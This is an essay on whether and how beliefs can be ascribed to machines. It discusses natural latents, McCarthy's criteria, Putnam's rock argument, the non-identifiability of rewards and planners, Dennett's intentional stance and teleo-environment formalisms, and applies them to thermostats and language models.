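If the theorem's conditions hold approximately, so does its conclusion. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips the coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches, so the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about which side came up more often in the first. Since the two batches are also independent given the bias, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the more frequent side of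 the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many scientific concepts are approximately natural. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because we can estimate it from any sizeable region, and once we know the temperature, the details of distant regions are nearly independent. If so, a machine that has never had a variable for temperature should still have a variable that determines the temperature.

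### Limits of the guarantee

A natural latent doesn't always exist, and many variables we want to ask about aren't natural over our observations. The state of the pump outside the monitor's room isn't natural over two single sounds, because one hum isn't enough to determine it. Sunshine isn't natural over temperature and wind for the same reason.

The approximate version of the theorem needs particular care in cases like the vault. Suppose one video in a thousand that appears to show the diamond is fake. Any stretch of video then leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so its presence nearly meets the redundancy condition. But the small error the theorem allows could consist entirely of the fakes, which are the cases the reporter was built to detect.

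Even an exact guarantee shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The function from the machine's variable to ours may also be extremely complicated. If it is, Christiano and colleagues' objection to penalising complexity still applies.

The theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions. In an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell show that nearly the same predictions may not be enough. In their example, a cable carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would persuade either agent of the other's view. That is very little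 compared with a million bits, yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire message, while the second agent's is empty because in its view the input and output have nothing in common.

One reader of the post doubted that this was a defect, because a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up their whole subject. Another pointed out that the agents in the example live in very different worlds, while a person and a machine trained on human text probably don't. Wentworth and Lorell partly fixed the problem by constructing natural latents so that agents with similar predictions roughly agree on what each value implies about the observations. Their bound on the disagreement gets worse as the number of observed variables grows.

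Another question is which natural latents a machine will have. A commenter, Adragna, objected that any set of data contains a huge number of them. All the dogs in a collection share whatever makes them dogs, but the grey, three-legged dogs share something more, and so does every other subset. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents over the same pair of observations determine each other, so the large number comes from the many ways to choose the observations. Their theorem assumes that the two agents have already agreed how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Somebody therefore still has to choose which parts of the world the latent variable explains, even though nobody has to list its values in advance.

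## Whether a general definition of machine belief is possible

Every definition so far needs an observer to supply something for each case, such as a list of alternatives, a goal, a decision rule or a way of dividing up the observations. A general definition would determine what any machine in any world believes in each of its states from facts about the machine and the world. McCarthy considered such a definition in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, decided that he couldn't give one and proposed a substitute.

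### Judging a whole ascription

McCarthy used the term first-order structural definition for a table, B(s, p), that matches a machine's states to beliefs, like the one for the thermostat. Anyone who knows how a particular machine works can write one for it. A general definition would be B(W, M, s, p), where M is the machine and W is the world around it. McCarthy wrote of this general definition, "I think it is impossible", but offered no proof.

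His substitute is a second-order definition, β(W, M, B), which applies to a whole table B. It is true when B is a good account of what machine M believes in world W. "Good" means that the table agrees with our ideas of what M would believe, not that the beliefs are true. McCarthy sketched seven criteria for a good table:

1. The machine believes sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its beliefs.
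2. Its beliefs change in a reasonable way. New ones follow from old ones or arrive as messages or observations, and the whole set doesn't change too fast.
3. Its beliefs are as consistent as possible, although an observer will sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent ones.
4. If some of its beliefs express goals, it does what it believes will achieve them.
5. If it makes assertions, it believes them, unless the observer also ascribes to it a goal that involves lying.
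6. Where the case calls for it, the machine has beliefs about itself, such as that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston.
7. The table contains no more beliefs than the observer needs to account for the machine's behaviour and changes of state. A table that fits a family of machines is better than one that fits a single machine.

The demand for economy is there partly to make sure that stones get no beliefs.

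The thermostat example shows how far the criteria narrow the possible ascriptions of belief. A table recording whether the thermostat believes each of three sentences in each of its three states has nine entries, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible tables. Consistency allows it to believe at most one of the three rival sentences in each state, which leaves 4³ = 64 tables. If the observer also ascribes the goal that the room should be OK, and requires the thermostat to act on its beliefs, then it must believe "too cold" when it turns the heat on and "too hot" when it turns the heat off. This leaves McCarthy's table, which ascribes the belief that the room is OK in the middle band, and one that ascribes no belief there. Economy arguably favours the second, because no belief is needed to explain why the thermostat does nothing in the middle band.

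McCarthy had a rule for such cases. A machine believes p if all the reasonably good tables agree that it does. If both of the remaining tables are reasonably good, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold or too hot when it acts, but doesn't believe that the room is OK. (The rule needs a proviso that at least one table is good. Otherwise all the good tables trivially agree on everything, and a machine with no good table believes every sentence.)

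McCarthy doubted that anyone could define belief directly in terms of states, machines and worlds. His rule of agreement gives an answer for every machine in every world, but it does so by referring to all the tables that meet the criteria, and the criteria contain words such as "obvious" and "reasonable". He conjectured that logicians could prove that some second-order definitions don't reduce to first-order ones. He also suspected that many philosophical arguments against reducing the mind to physics are really sketches of arguments that mental concepts need second-order definitions.

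The criteria don't guarantee that only one table will pass. McCarthy still expected the ascription to be nearly unique, and compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. A solver who finds a cipher that turns the text into a plausible message can't prove that no other cipher would, but people almost never find two solutions unless the cryptogram is very short. He added that if radically different ascriptions were often equally good, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in our acquaintances' beliefs. He admitted that he would be somewhat embarrassed if a program was designed to store its beliefs as sentences and an entirely different set of beliefs met his criteria.

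### A rock with two beliefs

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam presented an argument that threatens near-uniqueness in the most extreme way. He claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. A system implements an automaton if its physical states correspond to the automaton's states and follow one another in the same way. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction:

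1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity affect it constantly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Group its physical states by the minute in which they occur, and call the groups s₁ to s₇.
3. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B, so that it runs through ABABABA.
4. Let a be the state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let b be the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.

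The rock goes through the sequence of states abababa. An observer who labels state a "the room is too cold" and state b "the room is too hot" has a table that assigns a belief to each of the rock's states. Under McCarthy's requirement of economy, stones that don't change have no beliefs, but this rock changes constantly when examined closely enough.

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened in a single run. To implement an automaton, a system must go from a to b whenever it is in a, however it got there. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a physical state that belongs to none of the seven groups. The automaton may also have rules that it didn't use on this occasion, and a system that implements it must be disposed to follow those too. Chalmers doesn't rely on the further complaint that "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" isn't a natural state, because he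 doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude such groupings.

Chalmers then shows that this reply isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably passes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. Marks on the surface could serve as the dial. Such a rock implements every automaton that has no inputs, including the rules the automaton never uses.

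Adding inputs excludes most rocks, because a rock with a clock goes through the same sequence whatever happens to it, but a machine that keeps a log still qualifies. Suppose one program answers 0 to every number, and a second works out whether each number is prime but answers 0 regardless. If the first program also has a dial and a log of its inputs, it implements the second, because each possible log corresponds to a definite stage of the second program's calculation. An observer could therefore ascribe the belief that 7 is prime to a program that has only recorded the number 7. Halpern and Moses openly accept a similar consequence of their definition of knowledge.

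Chalmers therefore requires the parts to match as well as the whole. He describes an automaton's state as a list of substates, assigns each to a separate region of the physical system, and requires the regions to depend on one another as the substates do. A system of logs could still imitate this, but every region would have to record the contents of every other region at every step. With three regions, the logs would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps, so no physical system could do this for long. Chalmers concedes that such a system is logically still a counterexample, and that requiring separate regions may be too strict for computers that move data around in memory.

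In reply, Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it runs a program. The dispute is about whether a computer's states could amount to a mind, and in that context one may well wonder how things that never happened could matter. But they matter to an observer who ascribes beliefs in order to predict, because he wants to know what the machine would do if the room got colder, and a table that fits only the past seven minutes doesn't tell him.

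Chalmers's condition therefore rules out the rock as a serious rival to the thermostat, but a machine that meets the condition may still implement more than one automaton. Chalmers accepts that one computer can run two AI programs at once, and that mental properties may then belong to the system paired with one of its automata. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a system to implement different complex automata simultaneously. In such a case, "What does this machine believe?" has no answer until we specify which automaton we mean.

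### Trading beliefs against goals

Suppose everyone agrees on which states the thermostat has and how it moves between them. An observer can still exchange one belief for another by changing the goal, or the way in which the thermostat pursues its goal. Here are four explanations of why it turns the heat on:

| Goal | Belief | How the thermostat acts |
|---|---|---|
| The room should be OK | "The room is too cold" | For its goal |
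| The room should not be OK | "The room is too hot" | For its goal |
| The room should not be OK | "The room is too cold" | Against its goal |
| None | "The room is too cold" | By reflex |

A thermostat that wants an uncomfortable room turns the heat on when it believes the room is too hot and off when it believes the room is too cold. When it believes the room is OK, it leaves the heat as it is and lets the temperature drift away from the setting. Its beliefs are consistent and it always acts on them, so it meets most of McCarthy's criteria as well as the ordinary thermostat does. One could object that its belief that the room is too hot doesn't come from observation, because cold air bent the strip. But McCarthy allowed for false beliefs, and the table was supposed to settle, among other things, whether the bent strip is a true sign of cold or a misleading sign of heat.

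Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The agent's policy π specifies what it does in every state. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes, including its false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π.

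They assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching the agent for longer can't help. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output π whatever the reward function is.

That planner looks like a cheat, and one would hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They describe three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

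- a planner that outputs the policy regardless, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.

All three are nearly as simple as possible. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy from it with a very short program that applies the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, so it is close to that minimum. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could always design a language in which a favourite explanation is one character long.)

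Reversing both parts of a sensible pair also adds almost no complexity. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), in which the agent wants the opposite of what we thought and always acts against its wishes. For example, the thermostat can be described as wanting an uncomfortable room and acting against that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Part of their case is that a reasonable pair must specify many details of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains these details, however, so the conjecture depends on whether a reasonable pair contains further information. They argue that it does, because judgements about what is rational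 depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them.

One reply is that the reasonable pair may be the shortest way to produce the policy. Suppose the pair takes 9,980 bits to write down and applying the planner to the reward takes another 20, so the policy takes 10,000. An absurd pair that adds 50 bits to the policy takes 10,050, and simplicity favours the reasonable pair. If the reasonable pair instead takes 12,000 bits because it contains extra judgements about rationality, simplicity favours the absurd pair. Physicists face the same choice when they divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, since a "law"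 that lists every event fits any initial conditions. They reject such a law because the known laws generate the events from a much shorter description. It is an open question whether human or machine behaviour has a similarly short description in terms of goals and planning, and the simplest way to predict it may involve neither.

This reply is weak against the reversed pair, which differs from the original only by a couple of minus signs. Looking inside a machine doesn't necessarily help either. An engineer who finds a number stored for each outcome still has to work out whether the machine seeks high numbers or avoids them, and what it takes the outcomes to be.

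Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People usually agree about what other people want, so they must share such assumptions. This also explains why McCarthy noticed so little ambiguity in the beliefs of his acquaintances. But the assumptions people share about one another may not hold for a thermostat or a language model.

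### What interpretationists add

Interpretationists make some of these assumptions explicit. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises Dennett's procedure. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. As a first approximation, the observer assumes the system believes all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward when the system falls short.

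This rules out the perverse thermostats. The strip's history has made the information that the room is too cold available, so the observer ascribes that belief rather than its opposite. The designer's purpose determines the goal, and the assumption of rationality excludes a thermostat that always acts against its goal. This does not rule out a thermostat that acts by reflex, because an engineer can predict its behavior without mentioning goals.

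For Dennett, to believe p is just to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes the belief that p. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict human society particle by particle, as we can predict a thermostat. They would not need to ascribe beliefs to us, but they would miss a real pattern in our behaviour. In his view the pattern is objective, although only someone who ascribes beliefs can see it. He also thinks that when there is no fact about exactly what somebody believes, the absence of that fact is objective.

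Dennett also explained why simple machines have such indeterminate beliefs. If someone connects the thermostat's mechanism to a float in a water tank, it will regulate the water level, and with other connections it could regulate the speed of a train. We can ascribe to the mechanism only a belief that something is too much or too little. In McCarthy's terms, it is like a cryptogram too short to have a single solution. A machine with cameras, several ways of measuring temperature and many possible actions is harder to reconnect without changing how it works. Each of its states fits a narrower range of environments, so there are fewer things the state could be about.

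That only partly supports his expectation of near-uniqueness for complex machines. A longer text eliminates most wrong ciphers because they turn the extra letters into nonsense, but Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair fits any amount of behaviour exactly as well as the original. Only the assumption that the machine is more or less rational rules out the reversed pair.

The philosopher David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a person could work out what that person believes and wants. Like Dennett, he answered that the interpreter should ascribe attitudes that are reasonable given the person's experience and that make sense of their behaviour. He later added that interpreters should prefer to ascribe beliefs about natural properties, such as being green, over beliefs about arbitrary collections of things. This preference would help when two strange interpretations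 are equally rational, but it depends on an objective distinction between natural and unnatural properties, much like the one Chalmers was reluctant to rely on for physical states.

Wilder recommends a guide by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman to what ChatGPT wants, which shows how interpretationist ideas might apply to language models. Applying them can be difficult. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty. One interpreter thinks that it wants to help the user and has a false belief about the treaty. Another thinks that it wants to produce a likely reply and has a true belief about what people usually write. Both would have predicted the answer. To decide between them, an observer needs a situation in which the two interpreters would predict different actions, such as the chatbot finding the treaty itself in an archive, with a year on it that people seldom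 write.

Predictions about new situations are also where critics find interpretationism weakest. In a comment on jbkjr's post, Rohin Shah grants that an interpretation may predict a system well in every circumstance anyone has observed, but asks why it should keep doing so in circumstances unlike those. jbkjr replies that one can require an interpretation to hold up in new circumstances, but agrees that the reason to expect this must come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside. Another commenter, Chris Leong, gives the example of a metal ball that somebody moves with a magnet. An observer might predict the ball's movements very well by ascribing goals to it, yet few people would say it has any.

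*Preferences as an instinctive stance* raises a different concern, about the purpose of interpretation. It contrasts Dennett's strategy, which aims to predict people, with a stance that aims to find out what they want in order to satisfy it. Interpretations that predict equally well are equally good for Dennett's purpose, but not for someone who will act on the goals or beliefs they contain. An owner who thinks that the thermostat wants an uncomfortable room would predict its behaviour correctly. But if it wants a comfortable room, as we ordinarily assume, the owner would not help it by opening the windows in winter.

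### Belief relative to a theory of rationality

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, explicitly include the assumption of rationality in the ascription. They build on an earlier definition by McGregor. A system is an as-if agent with respect to (R, C) if its effects on its environment are roughly the rational decisions under a theory of rationality R with cognitive parameters C. They take no position on whether such a system is truly an agent. Two observers who use different theories can therefore ascribe different beliefs to the same machine without contradicting each other.

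In their own theory of rationality, a rational system maximises the probability that it will succeed at least once. An observer who knows how the system would respond to every series of inputs looks for an imaginary environment in which that behaviour would be optimal. This "teleo-environment" includes a signal that marks success, which the system can't detect, and it represents the system's beliefs and goal together. It needn't resemble the system's real surroundings, so the theory can ascribe false beliefs to the system.

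The test is too easy to pass. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, possibly a trivial one. For example, any behaviour suits an environment in which success is certain whatever the system does. They also prove that if a system's behaviour involves no randomness, some environment makes that behaviour the only optimal one. In that environment, the slightest departure from what the system actually does permanently ruins its chances of success. On this interpretation, a thermostat turns the heat on because it believes that it would otherwise lose its chance of success for good. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an ascription is rarely if ever useful, but they acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank it below a better one.

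The framework shows precisely how a credence can depend on the theory of rationality. Suppose a robot has to deliver at least one of two parcels. It sends the first down a chute, which delivers it with probability 0.9, and can't see the result. It must then press a button for the second parcel. The green button works only if the first parcel got through, and the red only if it got stuck. An optimal robot presses red, because green would help only if the robot had already succeeded.

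What does this robot believe about the first parcel when it presses red? The observer has at least two consistent answers:

| How the observer describes the goal | Credence that the first parcel got through | Best button |
|---|---|---|
| Success still counts, and the robot updates as if it hasn't yet succeeded | 0 | Red |
| Only the first success counts, and the robot updates by Bayes' rule | 0.9 | Red |

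McGregor and colleagues call the first kind of updating "value-laden filtering". They prove that if a system is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after each step it is optimal for the teleo-environment updated in this way. They also show how to rewrite any goal so that ordinary Bayesian updating works instead. The robot behaves the same under both descriptions, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour whether the credence is 0 or 0.9. An observer who overlooked the words "at least one" would think the robot was just trying to deliver the second parcel, and would infer a credence below a half.

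The parameters C can represent limits such as a small memory. A machine may then count as rational because it does as well as any machine with those limits could. For some limits, the guarantee about updating fails. In a classic puzzle, a driver has to make the same decision at two identical junctions and can't remember whether he has already passed one. His best policy is to choose at random, and McGregor and colleagues show that no ascription of beliefs that updates by value-laden filtering fits this policy.

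McGregor and colleagues' teleo-environments also don't distinguish a belief that a jar contains seven biscuits from a belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. They think telling these beliefs apart would need an account of how a system processes information, which might also explain the system's delays and errors.

### Does the standard fit the machine?

Wilder argues that if ascriptions of belief are relative to a standard of rationality, an observer can't avoid this by dropping the standard and looking for whatever predicts the machine best. A pendulum is perfectly predictable but has no beliefs. To describe a machine as having beliefs, an observer has to specify how its beliefs, statements and actions are supposed to fit together. Any such specification is an idealisation that the machine can fail to meet, and that people never fully meet either.

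Wilder doesn't regard these failures as a reason to give up, because attempts to explain apparently irrational human behaviour in rational terms have produced useful concepts. Examples are satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough) and rational inattention (ignoring information that would take too much effort to use). Researchers might discover similar concepts for language models by asking how a model departs from the ideal.

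But a standard that people developed for people may fit a machine badly. In one of Wilder's own examples, a language model that developers train to behave badly in one respect may take on a whole persona that goes with that behaviour. He observes that the traits in such a persona combine in ways that resemble human character, but the model's switching between personas doesn't. Chen and colleagues found that shortcuts often beat exact Bayesian calculation, so an observer who insisted on Bayes' rule would count some of the model's better answers as failures of belief. And if people can't agree about the Allais paradox, it isn't obvious whose standard the machine should meet.

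An observer can always respond by changing the standard of rationality to allow for a small memory, aversion to risk or several personas. But each change brings the observer closer to counting every system as rational by some standard, at which point ascribing beliefs rules nothing out. A sensible precaution is to fix the standard before looking at the results and to choose one that the machine could fail. Smolin and Wilder did this when they required a higher hidden number to make "yes" more likely in every prompt. This requirement is far weaker than perfect rationality, but many imaginable machines would violate it.

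### One notion or several

McCarthy thought that more work would make his criteria somewhat more precise, but that they should stay rather vague because we want to ascribe belief in "a family of cases". He also gave a reason to think that one notion lies behind these cases, using an analogy with length. If physicists defined length by a procedure using a platinum bar, and someone later found a fault in it and proposed a better procedure, everybody would accept the new one. They would have rejected it if the original procedure had been what they meant by length. McCarthy concludes in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that the concept is more stable than any of its operational definitions.

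People treat definitions of belief the same way. Almost everyone who examines Rosenschein's definition as an account of belief thinks it is a defect that the definition doesn't allow false beliefs. If the definition simply stated what "belief" meant, it couldn't be wrong.

The other view is that belief is several notions, each exact in its own setting. This view can also draw on McCarthy, who described definition relative to an approximate theory. In his example, two ski instructors disagree about why a pupil fell. One thinks he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other thinks he fell because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film, they agree that it was the knees. According to McCarthy, they can agree because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight can vary independently. In the real world, there may be no single way to change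 only the pupil's knees. The question still has a definite answer within the theory, though whether the theory is any good is a separate question.

Savage defines credence relative to a set of states and acts, and Halpern and Moses define knowledge relative to a set of possible runs. Once someone has fixed these, a machine's credence or knowledge is definite. People can agree about what it is while disagreeing about whether to use that theory for that machine.

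The two views differ most when the exact notions conflict. A medical program might have internal states that encode a credence of 0.3 that a patient is ill, yet state a probability of 0.2 and screen patients as if it were 0.1. Someone who thinks belief is one notion has to decide which number is the program's belief, or conclude that it has no settled credence. McCarthy's rule of agreement would yield only what all three have in common, for instance that the program thinks the patient is probably not ill. Someone who thinks there are several notions can report all three numbers. A doctor who wants to know whom the program will screen needs 0.1, and an engineer who wants to improve its answers would start from 0.3.

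Reporting all three quantities is clearly more useful here, but it leaves out that the gap between them looks like a fault an engineer ought to investigate. We expect them to match, as we would not expect of unrelated quantities, because we think of each as a measure of what the program believes about the patient. We can therefore use the exact notions to measure, but we need the vaguer notion of belief to identify which measurements belong together.

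Neither view provides McCarthy's general predicate B(W, M, s, p), but nobody has proved that such a predicate can't exist. Defining one would require a rule that uses facts about each machine and its world to select the right theory for that machine. The rule would have to exclude the theory that a thermostat wants an uncomfortable room, without relying on anyone's idea of what a thermostat ought to want.
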